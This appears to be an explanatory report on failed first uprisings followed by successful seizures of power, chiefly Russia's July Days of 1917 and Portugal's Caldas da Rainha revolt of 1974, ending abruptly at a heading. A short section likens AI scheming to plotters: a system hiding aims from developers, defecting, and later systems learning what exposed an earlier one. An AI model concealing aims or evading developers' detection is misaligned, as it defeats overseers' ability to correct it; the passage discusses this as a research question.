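# Failed first uprisings that were followed by a successful seizure of power

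## What a failed first attempt is, and the questions it raises

Some governments defeat an attempt to overthrow them and then fall to another one within weeks or months. The two clearest cases are the July Days of 1917, which came before the Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia, and the revolt at Caldas da Rainha in March 1974, which came before Portugal's Carnation Revolution. Both first attempts collapsed within days, and both governments arrested the people they held responsible but fell before the end of the year.

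The July Days began on 3 July 1917, when armed soldiers of the First Machine Gun Regiment took to the streets of Petrograd (now St Petersburg), the Russian capital, to protest against the Provisional Government, which had ruled Russia since the fall of the Tsar earlier that year. According to Peeling (2014), in *July Crisis 1917 (Russian Empire)*, tens of thousands of workers had joined them by evening, and sailors from the Kronstadt naval base followed on 4 July. The crowds wanted the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers and a rival centre of authority, to take power alone. Most of the Soviet's leaders opposed this, and the rising fell apart after regiments that had stood aside turned against it. The government blamed the Bolsheviks, a radical socialist party, and jailed leading members, while the party's leader, Vladimir Lenin, went into hiding. Trotsky, in *The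 History of the Russian Revolution*, counts 111 days from 6 July, when Lenin went underground, to 25 October, when the Bolsheviks took power.

The Portuguese interval was shorter. On Saturday 16 March 1974, about 200 officers and men set out from Caldas da Rainha, a town north of Lisbon, to march on the capital and overthrow Marcello Caetano, who headed a dictatorship nearly 48 years old. A report from Lisbon dated 18 March, printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press as *Calm again in Portugal* (1974), described a government apparently in control of the whole country, with 20 to 30 more army officers in custody in addition to the marchers. Forty days after the march, on 25 April, the Armed Forces Movement (MFA), a network of mostly junior officers, brought the regime down. According to Pimentel's *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS* (2024), the operation took 19 hours, from a first radio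 signal late on 24 April to Caetano's surrender the next evening.

Russia in 1917 still used the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the modern one. The July Days of 3 and 4 July fell on 16 and 17 July in the modern calendar, and the October Revolution of 25 October fell on 7 November. This report gives all Russian dates for 1917 in the Julian calendar, known as Old Style, unless marked otherwise.

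After the first attempt, Caetano and the Provisional Government each had a list of enemies and a good excuse to act against them. One question is why this did not keep either of them in power. Another is whether the crushed attempt hurt the people who tried next, helped them, or made no real difference.

### First attempts, coups and premature risings

A first attempt is an open bid to overthrow a government, or an action the government treats as one, that fails and is followed by a later bid. The later bid may also fail.

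The definition has to cover actions that a government merely treats as a bid for power, because historians still disagree about what the July demonstrators were trying to do. Peeling summarises their views. David Mandel holds that the workers intended no violence and expected moral pressure alone to make the Soviet's leaders take power. Alexander Rabinowitch points to the machine-gunners' demands for the overthrow of the government, and Richard Pipes sees an early attempt by Lenin to take power with an armed mob. In *Three Crises*, written on 7 July, Lenin (1917) called the events "considerably more than a demonstration, but less than a revolution". Trotsky called them a "semi-insurrection" in his history.

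The government punished the Bolsheviks as insurgents, whatever the crowd had meant. Lenin (1921) conceded in *Marxism and Insurrection*, a letter written in September 1917 and published four years later, that the party's enemies would have treated it as a band of rebels in any case. The dispute over the crowd's aims matters much more for what the party could have learned, because a crowd that was not trying to seize power did not test a plan for seizing it.

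"Coup" is a narrower term. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) uses a definition from a dataset that Jonathan Powell built with Clayton Thyne: an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. A plot that the police break up before anyone moves does not count. An attempt counts as failed if the plotters do not hold power for more than seven days, so officers who take the palace and lose it on the fifth day are counted with officers who never reach it. The march from Caldas and the operation of 25 April both fit this definition, but the July Days fit it badly. Although soldiers began them, much of the crowd were factory workers, and the party that took the blame was outside the government. Statistics on coups therefore apply more directly to Portugal than to Russia.

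An attempt is premature if it begins before the movement's leaders have decided to act, or before they have finished preparing. The July 1917 rising began before the Bolshevik leaders had decided to act. They had called off an armed demonstration planned for 10 June as premature, and they urged restraint when the machine-gunners moved. They agreed to coordinate the action only in the early hours of 4 July, when workers and soldiers were already filling the grounds of their headquarters. The first Portuguese attempt began before preparations were finished. On 5 March, MFA officers meeting at Cascais gave a vote of confidence to preparing a coup. Eleven days later, while the MFA's captains were still working on their plans, a group of Spinolists, officers loyal to General António de Spínola, moved on their own. Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who planned the operation of 25 April, later confirmed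 that the MFA's coordinating committee had not controlled the early move.

Not everyone finds the word "premature" useful. In *Reform or Revolution*, Luxemburg attacked the reformist socialist Eduard Bernstein for warning workers against taking power too early. She argued that calling a seizure of power too early assumes a right moment fixed outside the struggle, when the struggle itself helps to bring that moment about. This objection has force against Bernstein, but it doesn't apply to the definition above, which compares the start of the action with what the leaders had decided and prepared by then. A historian can check both without a theory of when history is ripe.

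### Who makes the later bid

The sequel to a failed attempt can take three forms. The same plotters may try again. Others who watched the attempt fail may make their own. Or the movement may reach power by another route, such as by winning an election or gaining control of an institution it had earlier tried to pressure from outside.

Neither main case fits just one of these. In Portugal the government arrested the men who had marched from Caldas, and MFA officers who had refused to join them carried out the coup of 25 April, which looks like a bid by onlookers. But Otelo had taken part in the March attempt and escaped arrest, so there was also some continuity of people. Pimentel reports that some historians read the march as an attempt by the Spinolists to take over the leadership of the movement, and others as a manoeuvre to push them out of it. If the two groups were such rivals, the arrests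 may have removed competitors of the officers who went on to win.

In Russia, the Bolsheviks took power in October, but in July they had tried to hold back the regiment that started the rising. Their leaders watched on the first day and took part on the second. The July crowds asked the Soviet to take power, but its moderate socialist leaders refused. The Bolsheviks then changed their route to power. According to Peeling, the effects of the July rising included ending hopes of a peaceful transfer to the Soviet and confirming to the Bolshevik leadership that it needed to win control of the Soviet and organise any future offensive thoroughly.

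How one should judge the government's response to a failed attempt depends on who makes the later one and how. A purge is the removal, arrest or killing of known and suspected rivals inside the state, so it reaches only people the ruler can identify. If the same plotters come back, the government missed them or punished them too lightly. If onlookers to the first attempt carry out the second, the purge may have been thorough but aimed at the wrong people. If a movement changes its route to power, the purge may have worked in the sense that it closed the old route.

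### Does failure weaken a movement, teach it, or change little?

The argument that a failed attempt weakens a ruler's opponents is that it shows the ruler which officers were willing to act. Before an attempt, loyal and disloyal officers look much alike, and dismissing officers on suspicion alone risks making enemies of the loyal ones. Powell and colleagues argue that an attempt also makes the dismissals look legitimate and gives the ruler a pretext for purging opponents who had no part in the plot. On their account, a failed coup tends to push a country further along the path its leader had already chosen, whether towards democracy or towards harsher rule.

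Powell reached an opposing finding in an earlier study with Thyne, that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubles the chance that an authoritarian regime becomes a democracy. They reasoned that a failed attempt leads the ruler to expect more, so that opening up the political system begins to look safer than carrying on as before. The 2019 article disputes that result, partly because the datasets record when a transition was complete, not when it began.

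If crushed attempts do weaken plotters, rulers who survive one should face fewer serious attempts afterwards than similar rulers who never faced any, and deeper purges should prevent new attempts for longer. Russia and Portugal would then be exceptions, which incomplete purges might explain. There is slight evidence for this in Russia, where Peeling notes that the government never carried out its plans to disband unreliable regiments.

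Revolutionaries have more often claimed that movements learn from defeat. Trotsky (1930) called the July Days "only a reconnaissance that went deep", which had shown that Alexander Kerensky, soon to be prime minister, had no "democratic" army behind him. Lenin wrote in 1920 that October 1917 would have been impossible without the "dress rehearsal" of 1905, a revolution that the Tsar had survived (passage reprinted by the International Communist League, a Trotskyist organisation). In Portugal, according to a judgement that Pimentel quotes, the failure of 16 March forced the captains to tighten security considerably and prepare more secretly.

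These claims combine two effects: a failed attempt shows plotters where their plan and the regime are weak, and it also affects their supporters. Luxemburg had the supporters in mind when she wrote that workers acquire the political maturity to hold power only through long struggles in which they are probably beaten back more than once. Lenin made a similar point about Petrograd in a letter of September 1917. He wrote that the Bolsheviks could not have kept the city in July, though they held it at times, because their workers and soldiers would not yet have fought and died for it, and that the persecution of the party had since hardened them. This hardening came more from punishment that backfired than from learning, and it depended on the government's conduct as much as on the movement's.

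The claim that a failed attempt teaches plotters how to succeed is harder to establish than its supporters allow, partly because rulers learn from the attempt too. After Caldas the Portuguese general staff and the DGS, the political police formerly called PIDE, drew up a new plan of defence against another attempt. For the claim to hold, the plotters must have learned more than the regime did, or have been better placed to use what they learned. The claim also relies on the testimony of Lenin in 1920 and Trotsky in 1930, who were explaining a victory, and it is easy to find lessons in a defeat after winning. Luxemburg's version has a logical weakness as well, because if every defeat counts as preparation for the final victory, no defeat can count against the theory.

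Better evidence would be a record from between the two attempts that names a fault in the first and a change made because of it, followed by a second attempt that avoids the fault. Lenin's September letter comes fairly close. He wrote it six weeks before the seizure of power, without hindsight, and compared July with September on three points: whether the party had a majority among the workers and soldiers of Petrograd and Moscow, whether the unrest reached the whole country, and whether the party's enemies were wavering. But he was also trying to persuade his own Central Committee to launch an uprising, so he had a strong reason to sharpen the contrast.

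But the first attempt may change little, because the conditions behind it are still there. Lenin took this view in *Three Crises*, arguing that the crises of April, June and July 1917 all came from mass anger at the government and that it was absurd to think anyone could have produced them artificially. Future crises, he thought, might take other forms, but their substance would be the same.

The Portuguese regime had created a lasting grievance among its own officers. Skórzyński (2025) describes a rebellion of younger officers that began over their treatment in the army and ended up aiming to stop the colonial wars, which Portugal had been fighting in Africa since 1961 and which the government was determined to continue. Two days before the march from Caldas, senior officers gathered at a ceremony in Lisbon to declare their support for Caetano and the war. Arresting the marchers did not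 resolve the younger officers' grievance. The movement had also voted at Cascais, before the march, to back preparations for a coup, so the captains might well have acted that spring even if the march had not happened.

Evidence would support this view if the second bid was already under way before the first one failed, as in Portugal, if regimes under similar strain that never faced a failed attempt fell about as often as those that did, or if attempts stopped once the ruler removed the grievance, even without a purge. Zambia shows how easily the result of a shared cause can be mistaken for an effect of the failed attempt. President Kenneth Kaunda survived a coup attempt on 30 June 1990 and later lost a multiparty election, but Powell and colleagues point out that the coup attempt was itself a response to wider trouble. A cut in food subsidies had set off nationwide demonstrations, and the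 authorities had arrested more than 500 protesters by the day before the coup attempt.

Lenin's two texts of 1917 differ on this point. In July he attributed the rising to deep causes, an explanation that also served to defend the Bolsheviks against the accusation that they had staged it. In September he wrote that the history of July and August had "solely" created the Bolshevik majority, through the ruthless treatment of the party and the Kornilov revolt, a general's failed move against the government in August. But the two accounts are compatible if lasting conditions caused the discontent and the events after July determined which party gained from it.

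A failed attempt can also weaken some conspirators while teaching others. The failure at Caldas put many Spinolists in custody and made the remaining conspirators more careful. The two main cases cannot show how common these effects are. They are famous because the second attempt succeeded, and anyone who studied only them would probably overestimate how much people learn from defeat. Powell and colleagues put the number of failed coups since the Second World War in the hundreds, more than 100 of them in post-colonial Africa. A fair test has to include first attempts that were followed by another failure or by no further attempt.

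### The same question about AI systems

Writers on AI risk ask a similar question about an AI system that its developers catch acting against them. They call a system scheming if it hides aims that conflict with its developers' aims so that it can pursue them later. Defection is the point at which such a system stops cooperating and openly pursues its own aims. A warning shot is an early, survivable failure that reveals a danger before it becomes irreversible. Several agents were caught taking unauthorised actions in 2026, but an agent can do this without scheming. If a caught agent was scheming, its developers might be able to correct or withdraw it. But they might also leave in place the training that produced it, or later systems might learn what gave the first one away. Unlike Kerensky and Caetano, developers can also retrain the system they caught. Researchers would need experiments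 to find out whether retraining removes the aim or only its visible signs.

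## The July Days of 1917 and the government's response

By the summer of 1917 Russia had been at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary for almost three years, and the Provisional Government and the Petrograd Soviet shared authority in its capital. The government, under Prince Georgy Lvov, ran the ministries and the war. Most workers and soldiers were loyal to the Soviet, which had promised to support the government in return for reforms. The Soviet's Order Number One, issued on 1 March, gave control of weapons to elected soldiers' committees and told soldiers to obey the government only when its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. In April the Soviet's leaders also claimed the right to deploy the garrison themselves.

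Those leaders were moderate socialists from two parties. The Mensheviks, orthodox Marxists, believed that a period of liberal rule had to follow the fall of the Tsar. The Socialist Revolutionaries, a populist party, thought Russia could not survive the war without the generals and the industrialists. Several of these leaders had joined the cabinet in May. According to *The July Days*, an article by the Trotskyist group Fifth International, the two parties had 533 of the 822 voting delegates at a national congress of soviets in June, and the Bolsheviks had 105. Petrograd was well to the left of the rest of the country, and Peeling notes that by July the Bolsheviks had a majority in the workers' section of the city's Soviet.

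Rabinowitch (1976), in the Swedish edition of *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (*Bolsjevikerna kommer till makten*), puts Petrograd's wartime garrison at between 215,000 and 300,000 men. Most were poorly trained conscripts, and many had served at the front and did not want to return. In March the Soviet had handed power to the government on condition that the troops who made the revolution stayed in the capital. On 18 June the war minister, Alexander Kerensky, opened an offensive on the south-western front. It made early gains before units began refusing to advance. Meanwhile the army was drawing replacement companies out of the most radical regiments in the city.

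By 1 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had about 10,000 men and more than 1,000 machine guns by one journalist's estimate, was already planning an armed protest against such transfers. Late on 2 July four ministers from the Kadets, the main liberal party, left the cabinet over a deal on Ukrainian self-government. Their departure gave the protest a political aim, because many soldiers and workers reasoned that the Soviet could govern without the liberals now that they had left.

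### From 3 to 5 July

On the morning of 3 July several thousand machine-gunners broke up a meeting of their regiment's elected committees and chose a Bolshevik called Golovin as chairman. According to Trotsky, Golovin tried to slow them down by proposing that they consult other regiments and the Bolshevik Military Organization, the party's body for work among soldiers. They preferred the anarchist Bleichman, who told them that they needed no organisation because the street would organise them. The men set up a revolutionary committee under an ensign, Semashko, and sent delegates to the factories, the other regiments and Kronstadt to call on them to come out armed. The committee also sent guards to occupy stations and bridges.

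Two of the delegates arrived unexpectedly at three in the afternoon, while the Bolsheviks were holding a city-wide conference at their headquarters, the former mansion of the ballerina Mathilde Kshesinskaya. Mikhail Tomsky, speaking for the party's Central Committee, said it was impossible to talk of a demonstration "unless we want a new revolution". The conference told the regiment to submit to the party. The Central Committee confirmed the decision at four o'clock, sent its members to the factories to hold back the workers, and prepared an appeal for the next morning's *Pravda*, the party newspaper.

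By seven o'clock industry in the capital had stopped. When the machine-gunners reached the mansion an hour later, popular Bolshevik speakers urged them from the balcony to go home, but the soldiers shouted them down. The party's Petersburg Committee, which ran its work in the capital, then met with delegates from the conference, the regiments and the factories. They decided to stop resisting the march and to lead it peacefully to the Tauride Palace, where the Soviet's leaders sat. The Central Committee members present agreed. The marchers demanded the removal of the ten "capitalist ministers", an end to the offensive, and all power to the soviets. Gunfire on the Nevsky, the city's main avenue, left people dead and wounded.

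Lenin missed all of this because he had been ill at a house in Finland since 29 June. He came back on an early train on 4 July. Rabinowitch describes him reading the morning papers on the way, nearly all of which blamed the Bolsheviks for the unrest. One of his companions recalled years later that the anger in the press worried Lenin most.

Towards noon about 10,000 armed sailors, soldiers and workers from Kronstadt landed in the city and marched to the mansion, where they insisted on hearing Lenin, who was reluctant to speak. In Trotsky's summary, Lenin greeted them, said he was confident that the slogan of soviet power would win in the end, and appealed for firmness and self-restraint. He did not tell them to seize anything, although they had come to bring down the government.

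From there the crowd went on to besiege the Tauride Palace. When Viktor Chernov, the Socialist Revolutionary minister of agriculture, came out to speak, a worker reportedly shook his fist and told him to take power when people gave it to him. A group then forced Chernov towards a car. Trotsky climbed onto the car and asked those in favour of violence to raise their hands. Nobody did, and Chernov went back inside. He later told a government commission that he thought a small group had planned to arrest him without most of the crowd knowing.

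Inside, 90 representatives from 54 factories and workshops were presenting the marchers' demands. Irakli Tsereteli, the Menshevik minister who dominated the Soviet's leadership, replied that the Soviet could take no new decisions under such pressure. He proposed a special session of the soviets in two weeks, preferably in Moscow. Workers from the Putilov factory burst in with rifles, and the chairman handed one of them a printed manifesto with instructions for demonstrators to go home. The 176th Regiment also marched in from outside the city to demand soviet power. A Menshevik leader asked its commander for sentries, and the regiment guarded the Soviet's leaders against the other demonstrators.

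The government also had little protection. Pavel Miliukov, the Kadet leader, recalled that only war invalids and a few hundred Cossacks defended the military headquarters. The three Guards regiments that had not joined the Bolsheviks, the Preobrazhensky, Semyonovsky and Izmailovsky, had declared themselves neutral. According to *Lenin 2*, a biography by the British Trotskyist Tony Cliff, the government that day authorised General Polovtsev, the district commander, to disarm the machine-gunners and occupy the Bolshevik mansion, with the consent of the Soviet's executive. But Polovtsev had hardly any troops to send. In the evening he ordered two Cossack squadrons with field guns to the Tauride Palace, and armed workers and soldiers scattered them near the Liteiny Bridge.

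On the afternoon of 4 July, the authorities showed men of the Preobrazhensky Regiment documents that appeared to prove Lenin was a German spy, and the news spread through the barracks. By the time the Bolshevik Central Committee resolved to call off the demonstrations, in the small hours of 5 July, most of the marchers had gone home. At about four that morning, a detachment from the three formerly neutral regiments marched into the Tauride Palace while a band played the Marseillaise. The Soviet's leaders, who had spent a day and a half telephoning for help, joined in the singing.

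### The size of the crowd and the number of dead

Trotsky puts the number who took part on the second day at no fewer than 500,000 but gives no source. That is probably too high, though a crowd in the hundreds of thousands is plausible. Rabinowitch counts about 390,000 factory workers in the city. Adding the garrison brings the total to between 605,000 and 690,000, so Trotsky's figure would equal 72 to 83 per cent of the city's factory workers and soldiers. Families and men from Kronstadt also marched, which makes his figure a little easier to reach. Turnout was also high in places where the Bolsheviks were weak. At the Baltic shipyard, a stronghold of the moderate socialists, about 4,000 of 5,000 workers came out. But much of the garrison stayed in barracks. An account quoted by Cliff lists five regiments and an engineer battalion as having joined the machine-gunners by the middle of the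 first evening.

The casualty figures look further apart than they are because some count only the dead and others include the wounded. The official Commission of Inquiry, as Trotsky cites it, found 29 killed and 114 wounded, divided about equally between the two sides. That total of 143 compares with Peeling's figure of perhaps 400 dead or wounded. Claims that several hundred people died may come from misreading the larger total as a count of deaths.

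The commission's figure of 29 deaths is probably too low. The fight near the Liteiny Bridge alone killed seven Cossacks and six demonstrators and wounded about 39 people. If the figure is right, only 16 people died in all the other shooting over two days in a heavily armed city, including the gunfire on the Nevsky and rooftop fire at columns of workers. Wounded demonstrators also had good reason to avoid a government inquiry while soldiers were making arrests. By either count, most people on the streets did not use their weapons.

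### What the Bolsheviks intended

The government charged the Bolsheviks with organising an insurrection. Vladimir Stankevich, who was close to Kerensky, later called the July Days an organised rising by the party against the majority of the soviets. Others have described them as a spontaneous movement that the party tried to contain, or as the work of militant sections of the party acting against its leaders.

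Trotsky argues that the movement was spontaneous, and the timetable of 3 July supports him, since the party's conference and Central Committee both voted against the demonstration after it had begun. He adds that nobody could have hidden a plan involving hundreds of thousands of people. When the Bolsheviks prepared an insurrection in October, they had to do it more or less in the open. Trotsky had a stake in the question, though, and had led a small allied group that merged with the party only after the July Days. His argument also shows only that the Central Committee had no plan. The machine-gunners' own committee had a rough one, and Bolsheviks were active in that regiment.

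In *Prelude to Revolution*, Rabinowitch (1968) concludes that militant factions within the Bolshevik party organised the rising against Lenin's wishes, and he challenges the view that the party was disciplined and obedient to Lenin. He attributes the divisions partly to rapid growth in membership. In his later book he adds that the Petersburg Committee and the Military Organization were fairly free to adapt their tactics to local conditions and stubbornly guarded that freedom. Both answered to new members, many of them soldiers who expected to be sent to the front.

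Some of Trotsky's own evidence fits this account. On the night before the second day's march, the Military Organization improvised a general staff under Nikolai Podvoisky, ordered armoured cars to the bridges and alerted garrisons outside the city. Ensign Semashko kept in touch with it throughout. Yet in June the Military Organization had published a warning telling soldiers not to trust any call to the streets issued in its name, and on 3 July it sent one speaker after another to calm the regiment. Podvoisky said the decision to march came as an "immense surprise". The Organization's leaders may have meant these appeals while many of its members ignored them. Trotsky concedes that many Bolsheviks were pleased to see the ranks go further than the party officially advised, and that party members in the factories did not always protest very insistently.

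The view that July was an attempted coup, which Richard Pipes supports, rests on different facts. Rebel troops took over the Peter and Paul Fortress, across a narrow canal from the mansion, and Fyodor Raskolnikov, who led the Kronstadt men, sent for artillery and a small warship. Peeling notes that when the leaders announced they would coordinate the movement, they left open whether to seize power by force if the Soviet refused to take it. Nikolai Sukhanov, a socialist memoirist who watched the events, thought the party had concealed its real aim after the defeat.

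The marchers walked past the main government buildings without entering them. Trotsky thought the Putilov factory's armed workers could have occupied those buildings alone, and that a Bolshevik lieutenant with four soldiers could have arrested the Soviet's entire leadership while the 176th Regiment stood guard. Grigory Zinoviev, one of Lenin's closest colleagues, persuaded tens of thousands of Putilov workers to disperse. Raskolnikov did not ask for his warship until 5 July, when the retreat had already begun, and he soon cancelled the request. Someone planning a coup would probably have done more to support it when the government had almost no troops.

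It is uncertain how the Central Committee would have acted if the three Guards regiments had stayed neutral. It decided to stop after those regiments had begun to turn, so the party may never have meant to seize power, or may have just lost its chance. Better evidence of the leaders' intentions comes from before the rising, when a private conference of leading Bolsheviks agreed on 22 June to hold back despite the mood in the factories and barracks. Martin Latsis, a member of the Petersburg Committee and one of the most impatient people there, reported that the plan was to wait until the ruling parties had disgraced themselves with their offensive, "and then the game is ours". The leaders wanted power but expected to get it later and on better terms, and they feared that an early rising would let the government blame them for the defeat at the front.

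Trotsky devotes a chapter to whether the Bolsheviks should have taken power in July. Like Lenin in September 1917, he argues that they could have taken Petrograd but not kept it. The neutral regiments would not have defended a Bolshevik government, and railway workers carried troops from the front to the capital without resisting. The provinces were less ready than Petrograd. In Moscow the party committee rejected a proposal to occupy the post office and telegraph stations, and its demonstration drew a decent-sized but unenthusiastic crowd. In Samara local Bolsheviks waited for a signal but, by their own account, could count on almost nobody. The textile centre of Ivanovo-Voznesensk was one exception. There 40,000 people marched, many of them armed, and the soviet voted to take control of the telephones and telegraph before it learned that the movement in Petrograd had failed. Trotsky guesses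 that if the Bolsheviks had taken power, the government would have blockaded the capital and crushed it as the French army crushed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of Paris, in 1871.

This defence of the party's caution comes from a man who was himself cautious at the time, and no one can test it directly. Some participants disagreed. A worker named Metelev wrote five years later that the mistake had been to offer power to the Soviet and then march for two days when they could have been occupying banks and stations. But the reports from the provinces are hard to dismiss, since they come largely from local Bolsheviks who had no reason to understate their own strength.

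Miliukov, an opponent of the Bolsheviks, thought the July Days had been of "extraordinary value" to them as a technical trial, because it showed the party what forces it had, how to organise them and what resistance to expect. He and Trotsky both wrote after October, but Miliukov had nothing to gain from making the defeat look useful.

### The repression, measure by measure

For a few hours on 5 July a peaceful settlement seemed possible. A delegation from the Soviet's executive, led by the Menshevik Mikhail Lieber, went to the mansion and made a deal. The Bolsheviks would send the sailors home, take the machine-gunners out of the fortress and pull back their armoured cars. In return the government would allow no reprisals and release everyone it had not accused of ordinary crimes. Then troops began arriving from the front. According to Trotsky, when the Bolshevik Lev Kamenev reminded the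 executive of the agreement, Lieber answered that the correlation of forces had changed.

The accusation that the Bolsheviks had taken German money caused most of the harm to the party in the first days. It won over regiments that had not responded to appeals from the government and the Soviet, and Sukhanov noted that people in the city centre risked arrest for calling Lenin an honest man. On 6 July a German counter-attack broke through along about 13 kilometres of the front, and the news, which reached the capital the next day, strengthened the accusation. Miliukov admitted that from 8 July the newspapers deliberately printed frank telegrams about the defeat, which readers could easily connect with the riots. Trotsky believed the reaction would have been much weaker if the rising had come a week later, after the public had heard of the breakthrough and blamed the government for it. Despite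 the effect of the news from the front, the anger against the party did not last.

At dawn on 5 July, soldiers raided *Pravda*. They wrecked the editorial office and the printing plant, for which workers had collected money over three months, and beat and arrested the staff. Lenin had left shortly before. The authorities then closed the entire Bolshevik press. The party issued a substitute leaflet almost at once, and on 6 July a gang killed a young worker, Voinov, who was handing it out. In his diary for 9 July, which Trotsky quotes, Latsis wrote that nobody dared to print for the party any longer and that it would have to set up an underground press.

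The authorities arrested hundreds of people by Cliff's account, many of them indiscriminately. Patrols stopped people on the street, examined their papers, and took away workers, soldiers and sailors who looked suspicious. The government ordered Lenin's arrest on 7 July, and he and Zinoviev went into hiding. According to Latsis's diary entry for 9 July, Lenin met the Petersburg Committee in the watchman's room of a car factory in the Vyborg district and talked its members out of a general strike. The hunt for other leaders was slow. Trotsky was still making speeches to the Soviet's executive a week before his arrest, and by 24 July he was in solitary confinement. Kamenev also went to prison.

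The seizure of the party's headquarters was a limited victory for the government. Early on 6 July, parts of several regiments advanced on the mansion with two cannon and eight armoured cars. The last 120 or so Kronstadt sailors ran across to the fortress, and the soldiers found only a few employees inside the mansion. Joseph Stalin, acting for the Central Committee, and a Menshevik negotiator then persuaded the sailors to give up their weapons, and the government sent them back to Kronstadt by barge. Most of their comrades had left the city quietly the day before, after their leaders warned them that the authorities meant to disarm them by force.

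**Disbanding the rebel regiments** could have mattered most. On 7 July the government ordered every unit that had taken part in the rising to be broken up and left the war and navy minister to redistribute the men. The order was never carried out, so the soldiers largely stayed where they were, near the factories and the party that had marched with them.

The navy was harder still to punish. On 4 July the assistant minister, Dudarev, ordered the Baltic commander to send destroyers against the Kronstadt landing and to sink any ship that sailed from Helsinki to join it. The admiral passed the orders to the sailors' elected committee, which sent a destroyer to Petrograd to arrest Dudarev. The government jailed the admiral, the committee's president and the 67 sailors who came as delegates, but the fleet had about 70,000 sailors in Finnish waters, too many to jail.

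On 12 July the government restored the death penalty for soldiers at the front who rebelled, deserted or refused orders. This pleased conservatives and was a striking step for Kerensky, who came from the Socialist Revolutionary movement and had become prime minister four days earlier. But the penalty did not apply to soldiers in Petrograd, so the men who had taken part in the rising would not face it unless the army sent them to the front. Even there, it could be enforced only if soldiers were willing to carry out the sentences. Before July, the Fifth Army had already charged 87 officers and 12,725 soldiers in a single case of mass disobedience.

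The Provisional Government banned street processions in the capital for a time and took powers to close publications that encouraged disorder in the army. These measures made another uprising like July's harder to stage, but they did less to weaken the Bolsheviks, who could still recruit in barracks and workshops.

### Why the repression stopped short

Lenin expected a much harsher response than the one that came. On the morning of 5 July he told Trotsky that the government would "shoot us down, one by one", and that this was the right time for it. According to Trotsky, Lenin was wrong because he overrated his opponents' courage and ability to act. Kerensky seems to have had similar doubts about his own side, since he later boasted of dismissing General Polovtsev for "irresolution". But the government also faced more serious obstacles than a lack of nerve.

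The treason case was weak, and the government never brought it to trial, although documents suggesting that Lenin might be working for the German General Staff were enough to change the mood of a barracks in an afternoon. The insurrection charge was little better, because it presented two chaotic days as the result of a plan. A court of inquiry reported that Semashko had been in continual touch with Lenin while calling out the regiments on 3 July, but Lenin was in Finland that day. The story that rebels had tried to arrest Kerensky was based on a car full of armed men near a railway station, whom nobody ever identified. The popular version of the seizure of Chernov cast Trotsky as its organiser. Chernov gave the inquiry an accurate account in secret but did not correct the story in public, and Trotsky suspected that he did not want to spoil his party's campaign against the Bolsheviks.

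The party also remained legal. The government arrested people it connected with the rising, but it did not outlaw the Bolsheviks or expel their deputies from the soviets. Their sixth congress met in Petrograd in late July and early August, within a month of the rising, and elected Trotsky to the Central Committee while he was in prison. Tens of thousands of people had joined the party since February. Much of its strength lay in factory committees and soldiers' meetings, so removing a few leaders made little difference. This loose organisation had allowed the rising to break out against the Central Committee's wishes, and it also helped the party survive the government's response.

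Outlawing the Bolsheviks would have required the moderate socialists to go much further than they had, though they were not lenient at first. In remarks published by the World Socialist Web Site (2010), Rabinowitch describes Tsereteli leading an effort after July to criminalise the Bolsheviks and strengthen the coalition with the liberals. But the politics of the repression soon changed. Wladimir Voytinsky, a Menshevik who had celebrated the arrival of loyal troops, later remembered "reactionary forces" that had done nothing to stop the riots and now hoped to benefit from them. Vigilantes were breaking into private flats in search of suspects. When the soldiers marched into the Tauride Palace, Yuli Martov, who led the left wing of the Mensheviks, had muttered that he was watching the start of a counter-revolution.

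The moderates had practical reasons to worry. The troops who came to their rescue on 5 July had placed themselves under the Soviet's authority and had not mentioned the government. The Soviet therefore kept its power only as long as workers and soldiers were organised, armed and willing to follow it. Disarming the factories and breaking up the garrison would have left it dependent on the goodwill of the officers' leagues and Cossack associations. The danger from the right was real by late August, when General Kornilov moved against the government.

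The government was also short of reliable troops. It needed dependable regiments to disband the rebel ones and take their place, but the collapse at the front was using up the dependable ones. Soldiers who seemed loyal in July did not necessarily stay loyal. The bicycle troops who came from the front to occupy the mansion and the fortress on 6 July went over to the Bolsheviks on the eve of the October seizure of power.

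## How the Bolsheviks recovered between July and October 1917

Three weeks after the July Days, the Bolsheviks' Sixth Congress counted 176,750 party members in 112 local organisations. Trotsky gives a partial breakdown in his history: 41,000 in Petrograd, 42,000 in the industrial region around Moscow, 25,000 in the Urals and about 15,000 in the Donets coal basin. The count is a poor measure of how much the repression had hurt the party, because branches may have reported names collected before the rising. It also included about 4,000 people from Trotsky's Petrograd group. The congress met half in secret, moving between two working-class districts.

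The press suffered more visibly. Before July the Bolsheviks had 41 publications with a combined circulation of 320,000, and Trotsky says the raids cut this by about half. At the end of August the main party newspaper was printing 50,000 copies, and around that time the Central Committee had only 30,000 paper roubles in its treasury. Trotsky wanted to show that the party won on its ideas, so he had a reason to make its resources look small. But circulation probably understates how many people the papers reached. Soldiers read them aloud and copied them out, and one remembered that his staff's printing plant reprinted *Pravda* articles to send along the front by motorcycle. Men of a Siberian division asked the liberal parties to stop sending them newspapers, because they only burned them to boil water for tea.

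After the government ordered the army to break up the rebel regiments, Kerensky approved its detailed plan on 11 July to remove 100,000 of the garrison's least reliable men, according to Rabinowitch's essay *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. The army was to disband six regiments completely, including the First Machine Gun Regiment and the 176th, which had ended up guarding the Soviet's leaders. Other units would lose only their guilty companies or individuals. Kerensky noted that he wanted the plan carried out forcefully and "without deviation".

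In the weeks after the July uprising, the army sent hundreds of soldiers who had taken part to the front, and it sped up the transfers in mid-August. But most field commanders did not want such men, and the government never completed the transfers, so the garrison shrank without becoming more loyal. Rabinowitch estimates that it may have fallen to about 150,000 by the autumn, at least 65,000 fewer than in February. Part of that fall came before July, when the army was sending men to Kerensky's offensive.

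Many junior leaders of the party's Military Organization were jailed, but its top leaders escaped arrest and began rebuilding it. Its newspaper for soldiers, which had sold 50,000 copies, half of them in the garrison, reappeared under a new title after a short break. The soldiers' anger over the party's alleged German funding also faded. As the scale of the German breakthrough became clear, it discredited the government and the Soviet's leaders, who were still committed to the war, more than the Bolsheviks, the only major party that had not supported the fighting. Rabinowitch concludes that the party had made up many of its July losses by late August, before General Kornilov moved against the government.

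### The lesson Lenin drew in July

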